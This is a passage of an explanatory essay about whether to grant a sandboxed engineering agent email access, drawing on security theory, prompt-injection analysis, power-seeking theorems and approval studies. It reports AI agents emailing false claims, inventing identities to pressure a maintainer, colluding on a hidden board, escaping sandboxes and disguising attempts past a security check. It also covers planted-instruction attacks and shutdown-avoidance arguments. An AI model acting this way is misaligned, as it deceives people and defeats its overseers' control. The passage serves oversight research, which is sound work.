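| Contractor's agent | The contractor's records of the earlier stage; the public internet | Run programs on the contractor's computers; send messages and files to anyone online |

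If every contact did everything the agent asked, the agent could learn the reason for the delay, the test results, what is in the competitor's files and the contractor's records, and anything on the public internet. It could also get the operators to change the delay on real pumps, let the competitor's designers read the project files, run its programs on the contractor's computers, and send messages to anyone online.

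So one new permission adds nine items to the agent's effective access. The ninth largely defeats the three-address limit, because the contractor's agent could forward a message to a fourth address. The original agent would still have no outbound network access of its own, and a check of its settings would find nothing wrong.

This calculation gives an upper limit, not a forecast. Miller and Shapiro explain that a calculation based only on who is connected to whom can reliably show that something can't happen by these routes, or else that it might. Some of the things that might happen are still very unlikely. For example, the retired engineer probably wouldn't ask the operators to experiment on a working station because a computer program had emailed him.

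Knowing how the parties behave therefore allows a tighter estimate. Miller and Shapiro complain that thirty years of formal security research ignored behaviour and in effect treated every program as hostile. Researchers so "proved" that some useful protections were impossible, although programmers had already built them by placing a trustworthy program between the parties. In the pumping-station case, a lead engineer who read each message before it went out would have a similar role. The contractor's agent is the hardest contact to predict, because its job is to carry out requests.

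Miller and Shapiro also describe a rule, "only connectivity begets connectivity," that holds in the systems they favour. Two groups with no connection between them can't form one until somebody who can reach both introduces them. At the moment, only the people who control the agent's sandbox can connect it to the outside. Once the agent has a correspondent, that correspondent can introduce it to others, for instance by replying that a former operator knows more and giving an address. If the mail tool accepts only the three approved addresses, the agent will have to ask again before it can write to a fourth person itself.

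### Confidential information going out

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson showed how hard it is to stop a borrowed program from passing a customer's private data to the program's owner. The program could save the data in a file for its owner to collect later, or send it in a message. It could hide the data in the bill for its services, which it is allowed to send. It could even vary how heavily it uses the computer, in a pattern that another program could observe and decode.

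The strictest remedy is to forbid the confined program to call any other program. If it needs to call one that the customer doesn't trust, the customer must confine that program too. This condition is very hard to meet with email, because the company can restrict its own agent but can't stop a retired engineer from talking to his friends or a competitor's employee from talking to her manager.

Email is also like Lampson's bill because the message is supposed to go out. A filter could block attachments, and a careful agent would send none, but the question itself reveals information. If the agent asks the competitor's engineer whether the 90-second delay protects the motor or the pipe, she learns that the company is redesigning the station and may want the pumps to restart sooner. Both facts would interest a competitor bidding for similar work.

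A long correspondence is harder to control because a series of harmless questions can add up to a description of the design, and someone who checks each message separately may never notice. Surapani and colleagues list seven requirements for controlling what agents may do, and they count limits on this kind of accumulation among the unresolved gaps.

Information from the contacts can leak too. AI Village, a project described below in which agents work on open-ended goals, publishes its agents' conversations by default, and its emails carry a notice warning recipients not to share anything private. The pumping-station agent would store every reply in its context and its logs, so more people than the retired engineer expected might be able to read his candid remarks about a former client.

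### Untrusted instructions coming in

Replies from outside people and agents would enter the same context as the lead engineer's instructions. Willison explains that language models can't reliably weigh instructions by their source. He imagines an email telling his assistant that he wants his password-reset messages forwarded to the email's sender and then deleted. A human assistant would probably check with him first, but an AI system might follow the instruction without asking.

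Surapani and colleagues describe the same difficulty with two graphs. One shows who gave whom the right to act, and the other shows where information came from and where it can go. An inbox belongs in both, because the agent has permission to read it and it contains text from people who have no right to direct the agent. A system that checks only the first graph will classify both the agent and the email it sends as authorised, even if a stranger's message prompted the email.

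The contacts needn't be malicious. The retired engineer could forward an old thread that somebody else had tampered with, or an attacker could have taken over his account. The contractor's agent might repeat an instruction that someone had planted in one of its own sources.

Telling the agent to ignore instructions in its mail would defeat much of the purpose of writing to an expert. If the retired engineer replies "look at the pressure calculations for the long pipe before you change anything", the agent should look at them. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents often need to adjust their work to instructions they come across. In their view, whether an adjustment is legitimate depends on where the instruction came from and how much it changes the work. Advice about which calculation to read falls within the agent's task, but a request to send the engineer the complete drawings does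 not. Many cases between these two would be harder to classify.

They also reviewed 11 attacks on real agent systems and found that most involved information flowing where it shouldn't have. For several of these, they did not list excess privilege as part of the fault. Removing unneeded permissions is still a good idea, but it doesn't determine what an agent should do with a message it is allowed to read.

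### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to nearly the same combination that elastic least privilege forbids: private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant text that instructs the agent to steal the private data and send it out through the external channel. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such attacks. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the external channel, because they had no reliable way to stop a model from following the planted text.

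He is sceptical of products that claim to detect such text, because a filter that catches 95% of attacks still lets an attacker succeed by trying repeatedly. He advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the combination altogether.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this advice into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

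- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C is wider than Willison's third element because it covers an agent that deletes a customer's records as well as one that sends them to a thief. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

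The pumping-station agent now has only B, and ordinary email would give it all three. Meta's own example is an email assistant, and its suggestions for that assistant give three ways to bring the company's agent back within the rule:

| Property removed | What it would mean here | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrustworthy inputs | The agent receives mail only from senders the company trusts | A trusted sender can forward a stranger's text |
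| B, sensitive data | A separate session, with none of the project files, sends the question and receives the reply | The question itself may reveal something |
| C, free communication | The agent writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The recipient may pass it on, or the checker may miss something |

The separate session would start with only a question about the delay in its context, so the agent would have no drawings to leak if the reply contained a planted instruction. Someone would then have to copy the answer into the main session, which would still have no email access.

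The rule mainly concerns an attacker who takes control of the agent through something it reads. Meta says the rule doesn't replace least privilege or address the agent's own mistakes. An agent with no private data could stay well within the rule and still waste a stranger's time or try to deceive someone, and agents have recently done both.

### Work done by people outside the sandbox

An agent can use messages to get work from people its supervisor doesn't employ and may never have heard of. Even a well-meant email takes some of the recipient's time.

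AI Village, run by the nonprofit Sage, gives each agent a computer, internet access and an email account. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that AI Village's Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks in 2025. They were promoting a benefits eligibility checker and, later, a puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false statements, such as invented users and testimonials. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

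On Christmas Day 2025, the agents had a new goal of doing random acts of kindness, and one of them sent an unrequested thank-you email to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. The email made him furious. *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, an article from It's FOSS, quotes a summary in which AI Village later acknowledged hundreds of such emails to well-known programmers.

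Tekofsky was mostly interested in whether the agents told the truth. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, thought this missed the point, because the emails would have been an imposition even if they had been accurate. He wanted a human to decide before an agent takes up a stranger's time. The project's co-creator, Adam Binksmith, said the agents now had instructions not to send unsolicited email, and that he should probably have added them sooner.

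Willison first wondered why AI Village hadn't just disabled the mail accounts, then realised that agents with open access to the web could find other ways to send mail. The agents' effective access went beyond the accounts their supervisors had given them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a much more serious case in August 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in all on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

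In the worst sequence, an agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project. Maintainers decide which changes the project accepts, and the agent created false identities to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, and no technical barrier would reliably have prevented harm.

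The agent couldn't change the project's code itself, but internet access let it write to someone who could. AISI had expected the agents to use the connection for downloads and did not foresee that they would direct their efforts at real people. It now intends to require a positive justification each time it gives an agent internet access.

How far this applies to the pumping station is uncertain. AISI had chosen unusually permissive settings, and errors in some of the task instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Those errors can't fully explain its behaviour, because it acted the same way in other runs where it had what it needed. AISI also can't tell how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people. An ordinary engineering agent with a question about a pump is much less likely to invent identities. But if a supervisor gives it email for one purpose,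 it can also use email to persuade people, because the tool doesn't restrict it to that purpose.

### Coordination with other agents

A contact that is also an agent can reply within seconds at any hour, and it may have its own tools. Two agents can therefore exchange many messages before either supervisor looks at them.

In the largest known example, in July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test on tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. By mistake, some had impossible tasks. One of these agents set up an unauthorised message board and asked for help with its task. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

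METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, but ideas for cheating on the test later dominated. About 700 of the agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the test scored them.

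The board let the agents do things together that none could have done alone. Some ran experiments that risked their own tasks to get information for the rest. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Checking each agent's permissions would not have been enough to show OpenAI what the group could do.

METR's account is limited because its investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents they investigated were also taking a hacking test, and many could not complete their tasks honestly. The company's agent, by contrast, has a solvable task and wants to contact one other agent. Still, the lead engineer doesn't know which other agents the contractor's agent is in touch with, and each of them would add to the graph.

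Agents can also coordinate without a live conversation. In the AISI case, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files they could reuse. Later agents found and used them. Ending the first agent's session would not have removed the messages, accounts or files.

A more ordinary risk is that agents repeat one another's errors. When AI Village's agents promoted their benefits tool, the only charity that answered was Heifer International, which turned them down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents about the refusal but added that the charity had "validated" the tool. As Tekofsky recounts, Claude Opus 4.1 had correctly recorded the refusal in its own notes, but over many emails it came to write that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world.

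In the pumping-station case, the contractor's agent might guess that the delay was meant to let the motor cool. If the company's agent recorded this guess as fact, it would look to a later reader like confirmation from a former colleague. The new software might then restart a pump while the water in the pipe was still moving.

### Whether asking an expert is just good engineering

Engineers often ask former colleagues questions, and a safety policy that left the agent to guess why a pump waits 90 seconds would be a poor one. This objection is serious, and the AISI and Hugging Face incidents don't refute it, since both happened in hacking tests. How serious it is depends on which of the three contacts the agent wants to ask.

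A sensible employee would think about confidentiality duties before writing to the engineer at the competitor about a current design, and might well ask a manager first. The agent adds to the ordinary risk because it has the whole project in its files and can produce a detailed message in seconds. Even if the engineer answers honestly, she may know that the delay worked without knowing why anyone chose it, because she tested the station but did not write its software.

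The contractor's agent can run programs and reach the internet, and any text it has read could influence its reply, so contacting it is not at all like making a quick call to an old colleague. It also seems the least likely of the three to have the answer, unless the contractor's records contain it. If they do, the contractor could send the relevant document, which would add one file to the sandbox without adding a correspondent.

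The objection is largely right about the retired engineer, since he probably knows the answer and would learn little from the question. His memory might be wrong after so many years, but a human engineer who called him would face the same problem. He accounts for only two of the nine additions to the agent's effective access, and one of those is the answer the redesign needs. The other seven come from the two contacts who are less likely to know that answer.

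## What a request for access shows about the agent

The lead engineer may also take the request as a clue about the agent itself, but the same message fits both a charitable and a suspicious interpretation. The agent may have reached a limit, respected it and left the decision to the person entitled to make it. Or it may be trying to gain resources, as some theorists predict capable AI systems will, and have asked only because the sandbox left it no other way.

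### The argument that agents seek resources

The suspicious reading goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued that harmless goals do not make an AI system harmless. It described several "drives", such as protecting itself and acquiring resources, that an advanced system will tend to have unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. According to the thesis, agents with very different final goals will converge on some of the same instrumental ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claims that people often run together under this name. With the connecting step written out, the argument goes like this:

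1. Some things, such as money or continued operation, would help an agent achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Intelligent agents tend to pursue what would help them achieve their final goals.
3. So a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue these things.
4. They will pursue them so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses its power.

The last claim doesn't follow from the others, but Thorstad points out that predictions of catastrophe depend on it.

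Email clearly fits the first claim. A mailbox would be just as useful to an agent trying to sabotage the station as to one trying to redesign the software. Thorstad objects to inferring what an agent will do from what would help it. Agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

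Defenders of the argument reply that training may fail to give an AI system such scruples. Thorstad discusses some of their examples. Researchers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in a later setting with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent that collected permissions it had no use for would be making a similar mistake.

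Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. He told GPT-4o to suppose its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model's answer in conversation may not match what it does with tools. Tests described below found such a mismatch on the milder question of when to ask permission.

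### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to settle part of the dispute mathematically. It uses Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with states, actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

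"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there can expect 2/3, and with three states to choose from it can expect 3/4. More options therefore mean more power, even though the agent's goal is unspecified.

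The theorem depends on swapping rewards. For example, an agent at a junction can enter one room on the left or either of two rooms on the right. Each room has a different reward, and the agent will stay for good in the one it picks. If the best reward is on the left, swapping it with a reward on the right makes going right the better choice, so every arrangement that favours the left has a counterpart that favours the right. There are six ways to arrange the three rewards, and going right is best in four of them.

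A similar argument applies to shutdown. A switched-off agent is stuck in one state, while an agent that keeps running can usually reach many others. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown if the agent maximises its long-run average reward. In Pac-Man, for instance, an optimal player would tend to avoid dying immediately, even under reward functions unrelated to the game's score.

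In their first toy example, "most" meant at least half of the possible arrangements of rewards. The follow-up *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, raised that share to at least three-quarters. It also suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man.

The result rests on assumptions that the pumping-station agent doesn't meet:

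- The agent follows an optimal policy, though trained systems rarely do in complicated settings.
- The world has finitely many states and the agent can see which one it is in.
- Every arrangement of rewards counts equally, though designers try to choose good ones.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits but expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. Turner later became more doubtful. On his website, turntrout, he calls the focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame" and recommends the 2022 paper instead, because it has some chance of applying to realistic agents and training. Thorstad argues that such theorems don't establish the claim about catastrophe.

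The theorem's main limitation for the lead engineer is that it doesn't include a supervisor who can grant or refuse a request. It gives a reason to expect that many goals would favour having email, but it can't distinguish an agent that asks for email from one that breaks out of the sandbox to get it. A human engineer who found an unexplained 90-second delay would want to reach the same former colleagues. A careful agent, a careless one and a hostile one could all use the mailbox, so wanting it reveals very little about which kind of agent is asking.

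### Why an uncertain agent gains by asking

The charitable reading has a mathematical model too. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that is considering an action worth some amount *U* to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know *U*. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets out the problem, the human does know it. The robot has three choices:

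- It can act without asking, which is worth the average of *U*, written E[*U*].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A rational human allows it if *U* is positive and switches the robot off if *U* is negative, so this is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

What the robot gains by asking is the difference between that last amount and the better of the other two:

gain = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

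The gain from asking can't be negative as long as the human always answers correctly, because the human will allow the robot's action if it is good and prevent it if it is bad.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the agent acts without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it asks a perfect supervisor, the supervisor blocks the action in the bad case, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The gain of 6 comes entirely from the losses the supervisor prevents.

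The gain shrinks as the agent becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the supervisor makes mistakes. In the last column below, the supervisor gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

| Agent's estimate that the action is good | Acting unasked | Asking a perfect supervisor | Asking a supervisor who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
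| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

An agent that is 70% sure does better by asking unless the supervisor is wrong more than about 46% of the time. For an agent that is 99% sure, the limit is about 2%. If each question also carries a penalty of 0.5 for the supervisor's time, the agent that is 99% sure shouldn't ask even a perfect supervisor. These results depend on the agent's own estimate, so an agent that is wrongly sure of itself will skip the question when an answer would have helped most.

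The agent also gains nothing by asking if the supervisor approves everything. In the example, asking is then worth 1, the same as acting without asking, because the answer contains no information about *U*.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder kind of error, in which the human mostly gets unimportant decisions wrong, and they reach the same general result. For example, they say it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the self-driving car taking them to preschool. Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be of little use to them. In the paper's simulations, the agent lost more of its usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

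The model explains why a well-designed agent would ask, but two of its assumptions don't fit the pumping station well. The first is that the human knows what the action is worth, but the lead engineer can't tell in advance what the contacts will write or whom they will tell. The second is that the agent cares only about the human's interests. An agent with a different goal would gain nothing from letting a supervisor stop it, but if it had no other way to get email, it would still do better to ask than to go without. A supervisor therefore learns more from a request when the agent could have gone ahead without permission.

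### What agents do when something blocks them

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox. A newer internal model, which OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox.

In one evaluation, the new model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the benchmark's own instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published its method. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

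Earlier models had given up on publishing. OpenAI explains that they were less persistent and "did not manage to find vulnerabilities", so they may have accepted the limit or just failed to get past it. An agent that comes back to its supervisor may have run out of ideas, and a more capable version of the same agent might get past the limit instead of coming back.

On another occasion, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. A security check blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised the next one. It told the user that it was doing so to get around the check, but it didn't ask for permission.

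OpenAI suspended access to the model. It then trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks and added a monitor that watches the whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention since. It doesn't say how many incidents there were or how many tasks the model attempted, so the rate of incidents can't be calculated.

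Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, saw an early form of instrumental convergence in OpenAI's account, because the model got around restrictions to finish its assigned task. He doubted that it had merely forgotten its instructions and complained that the safeguards mostly caught its attempts without removing whatever caused them.

In both incidents, the model was after something specific to its assigned task. This fits the claim that agents pursue what would help with their goals, but neither incident shows an agent gathering power for a purpose of its own. One of the low-severity incidents is harder to explain this way. After noticing that a resource had disappeared, the model connected to other machines under its user's name and tried to connect to some that belonged to other employees, and OpenAI did not think it had a good reason to do so.

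Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a log of incidents inside the company. One agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. A third met a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer for other keys that might work instead of asking for permission. Anthropic calls these actions overeager, meaning that the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

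Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and each could also lead an agent to request access it shouldn't have:

| Reason | How it could produce the pumping-station request |
|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | The agent asks for three contacts and four weeks because more help might be useful |
| Honest mistake | The agent doesn't realise that one of the contacts works for a competitor |
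| Prompt injection | Someone has planted text in an old test record telling the agent to write to a certain person |
| A misaligned model | The agent has a goal of its own that email would serve |

When Anthropic wrote the list, it had not seen the last item in practice, though it tests every model for it. Because of prompt injection, even a polite request may not come from the agent itself, as in the simulated attack on elastic least privilege.

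An agent that has a proper way to request access may not use it. Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, describes such a case in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that could request access for employees. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and, within seconds, tried to change the permissions itself. Nobody had told it to do this, and nobody was attacking it. This is one developer's recollection, without a record that others could check.

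Both companies give their coding agents rules for what to do after a refusal. When a reviewer model in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to accept the boundary in good faith and look for a safer way, without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and escalates to a person. Codex has a similar instruction, as described earlier.

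Anthropic also tells the reviewer model to treat whatever the agent decides to do on its own initiative as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is only a question. By the same standard, an assignment to redesign control software doesn't authorise writing to former colleagues, so the pumping-station agent was right to ask.

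### Tests of whether models ask when they should

Controlled tests can establish how often agents overstep, but incident reports can't, because nobody writes one when an agent stops and asks. The tests first need a definition of overstepping. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares what an agent did with its "effective mandate", the scope a reasonable user would understand they had authorised. The grading instructions exclude excessive questions and refusals, so an agent that asked about everything would get an excellent score.

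Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents harmless tasks and counted their unrequested actions. In one test, the user asked the agents to tidy up, and three of the four destroyed an old settings file. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the full benchmark had 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which can continue without asking, took unrequested actions much more often than OpenHands, which asks first.

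Claude Code's rate was 0.0% when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do and 17.1% when the prompt left that out. The review interprets this as a sign that the agent was matching the sentence about scope rather than working out the limits from the task. Either way, a supervisor can expect an agent to be much less reliable about limits that nobody has stated.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. In one task, which resembles the pumping-station case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum, but doesn't authorise it to post there. In one run, the agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix. A test that measured only whether the agent finished the task would have counted this run as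 a success.

The agents were technically able to take the unauthorised action in every task, but they could also finish without it. A simulated user was available and answered only if the agent asked. Zhang and colleagues ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and with three harnesses, making 6,864 runs in all. They found the following:

| Group of runs | Share in which the agent exceeded its authorisation |
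|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent did not consult the user before finishing | 21.6% |
| Paired tasks with ordinary pressure, such as might arise in everyday work | 23.5% |
| Paired tasks with a planted malicious instruction | 17.6% |

The agents consulted the user in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, at 45.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, at 8.3%. The link between asking and staying within bounds remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. They describe it as an association because they didn't assign some agents to ask and others not to. Asking may prevent overreach, or the tasks that prompt questions may have limits that are easier to notice. Agents still exceeded their limits in about one in seven of the runs where they had asked.

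More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The three harnesses, including OpenHands, also had similar rates, so the advantage Qu and colleagues measured for OpenHands may depend on the tasks or settings. All the runs had a five-minute limit, and Zhang and colleagues counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed beforehand. A six-week project would give an agent many more opportunities to overstep.

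Models also seem more cautious when they judge an action than when they carry one out. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action, and the models could act, ask for approval, request a missing fact, or refuse. It then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools, without seeing the proposed action. All ten models stopped to ask less often in these tasks. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 40.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

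Several things changed at once between the two versions, so Pochampally can't identify which one caused the drop. Still, a lead engineer shouldn't take much comfort from an agent's good answers about when it would ask.

Most of the scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature. The models were 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to take the proposed action if the user had not asked for it. But whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to most models, which is worrying if an agent is to be given access to email. Each feature was tested with only 12 pairs, based on three kinds of situation, so models may respond more strongly to visibility in other settings.

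Pochampally also tested three of the models with explicit rules about when to act and when to ask. They averaged at least 97.3% accuracy, and all six of their mistakes were unnecessary questions. Since the models followed explicit rules this well, much of the trouble in the other tests seems to come from instructions that leave the limits unclear.

### How far a request should change the lead engineer's view

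The figures from Zhang and colleagues imply that the agent consulted the user in about 34% of the runs that stayed within authorisation and about 23% of those that exceeded it. Asking was therefore about one and a half times as common in the runs that stayed within authorisation, which gives an estimate of how informative a question is.

The following example uses that ratio, but all the other numbers are invented. Suppose the lead engineer starts out 80% confident that the agent is careful, meaning that it would keep within its limits even if it could get past them. Suppose also that a careful agent would ask in 60% of situations like this one, and an overreaching agent in 40%. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence, the chance that an agent that has asked is careful is

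(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 86%

So the request raises the lead engineer's confidence from 80% to 86%, which is a real improvement but a small one.

The request should probably count for even less in the pumping-station case. Zhang and colleagues left the unauthorised path open, so their agents could have gone ahead without asking. The company's agent has no outbound access, so even an overreaching agent would have to ask if it couldn't find a way out. If 90% of careful agents and 80% of overreaching ones would ask in that position, the lead engineer's confidence that the agent is careful rises only to about 82%.

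Many of the dangers of granting the request don't depend on how careful the agent is, so the request is no evidence about them. Suppose there is a 30% chance, again an invented figure, that the engineer at the competitor would show the agent's message to her design staff. That chance depends on her, her employer and what the message contains. If a perfectly careful agent sent her the same question about the delay, she would learn just as much about the redesign and could pass it on just as easily.

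## Whether approval works as a check

An agent that asks before acting gives its supervisor a chance to prevent a mistake, but supervisors don't always use it. Approval works as a check only if the approver understands the requests, can refuse them and sometimes does. Someone who can't tell what a shell command will delete doesn't understand the request. A manager whose project stops at every refusal can't easily refuse. And if an approver has said yes to the last thousand requests, another yes is very weak evidence that the next request should be granted.

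### Formal and real authority

Economists had a theory of this problem before people had to approve an AI agent's commands. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control.

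In their model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or none. At first neither knows what any project is worth, but each can make an effort to find out. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the boss finds out, she picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her.
- If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average. The number α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well their interests agree. She accepts.
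- If neither finds out, they do nothing, because a project picked blindly could turn out very badly.

The boss's expected gain is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − her cost of finding out

Suppose *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9. The boss makes her own choice 20% of the time and approves the subordinate's choice 72% of the time. In that 72% of cases she could overrule him, but she has no better information, and the option he prefers usually benefits her somewhat. He has real authority in those cases even though she has all the formal authority.

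Anything that leaves the boss less time to learn gives the subordinate more control. If she has so many projects to oversee that *E* falls to 0.05, she ratifies his choice about 86% of the time. Urgency has the same effect. Aghion and Tirole note that outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the thesis arrives usually have to accept it.

The model assumes that the subordinate's favourite never harms the boss, which is too generous an assumption for an agent's requests. In the earlier example, an action was worth +10 if good and −20 if bad. An approver who can't tell good requests from bad ones should approve every request if more than two-thirds of them are good, and otherwise refuse them all. The answer then doesn't depend on the particular request, so approval can't work as a check.

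In the pumping-station case, the agent has read all the old code and test records, and the lead engineer may have to take its word that they don't explain the 90-second delay. But the lead engineer probably knows more about the people involved, such as which contracts the competitor is bidding for and whether the retired engineer would welcome a question.

### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

The largest body of data on people approving agents' actions comes from Anthropic, which sells such an agent. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

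The 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users' efforts to avoid prompts are more revealing. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

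*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar pattern in 290 user reports. In 80 of them, the agent had acted under automatic approval, which some users accept to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, approving a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script allows whatever code the script contains.

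To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research company run a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the reviewer model in Claude Code's auto mode.

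| | Reviewer model blocked it | Reviewer model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the reviewer model stopped 937 (89%). Requiring both to approve would have stopped only six more commands than the model did alone. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat.

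The study has important limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and a developer might look harder at a command aimed at their own database. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer model would have blocked in the same test. It also published the results in an announcement promoting auto mode. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch less than half as many as the model.

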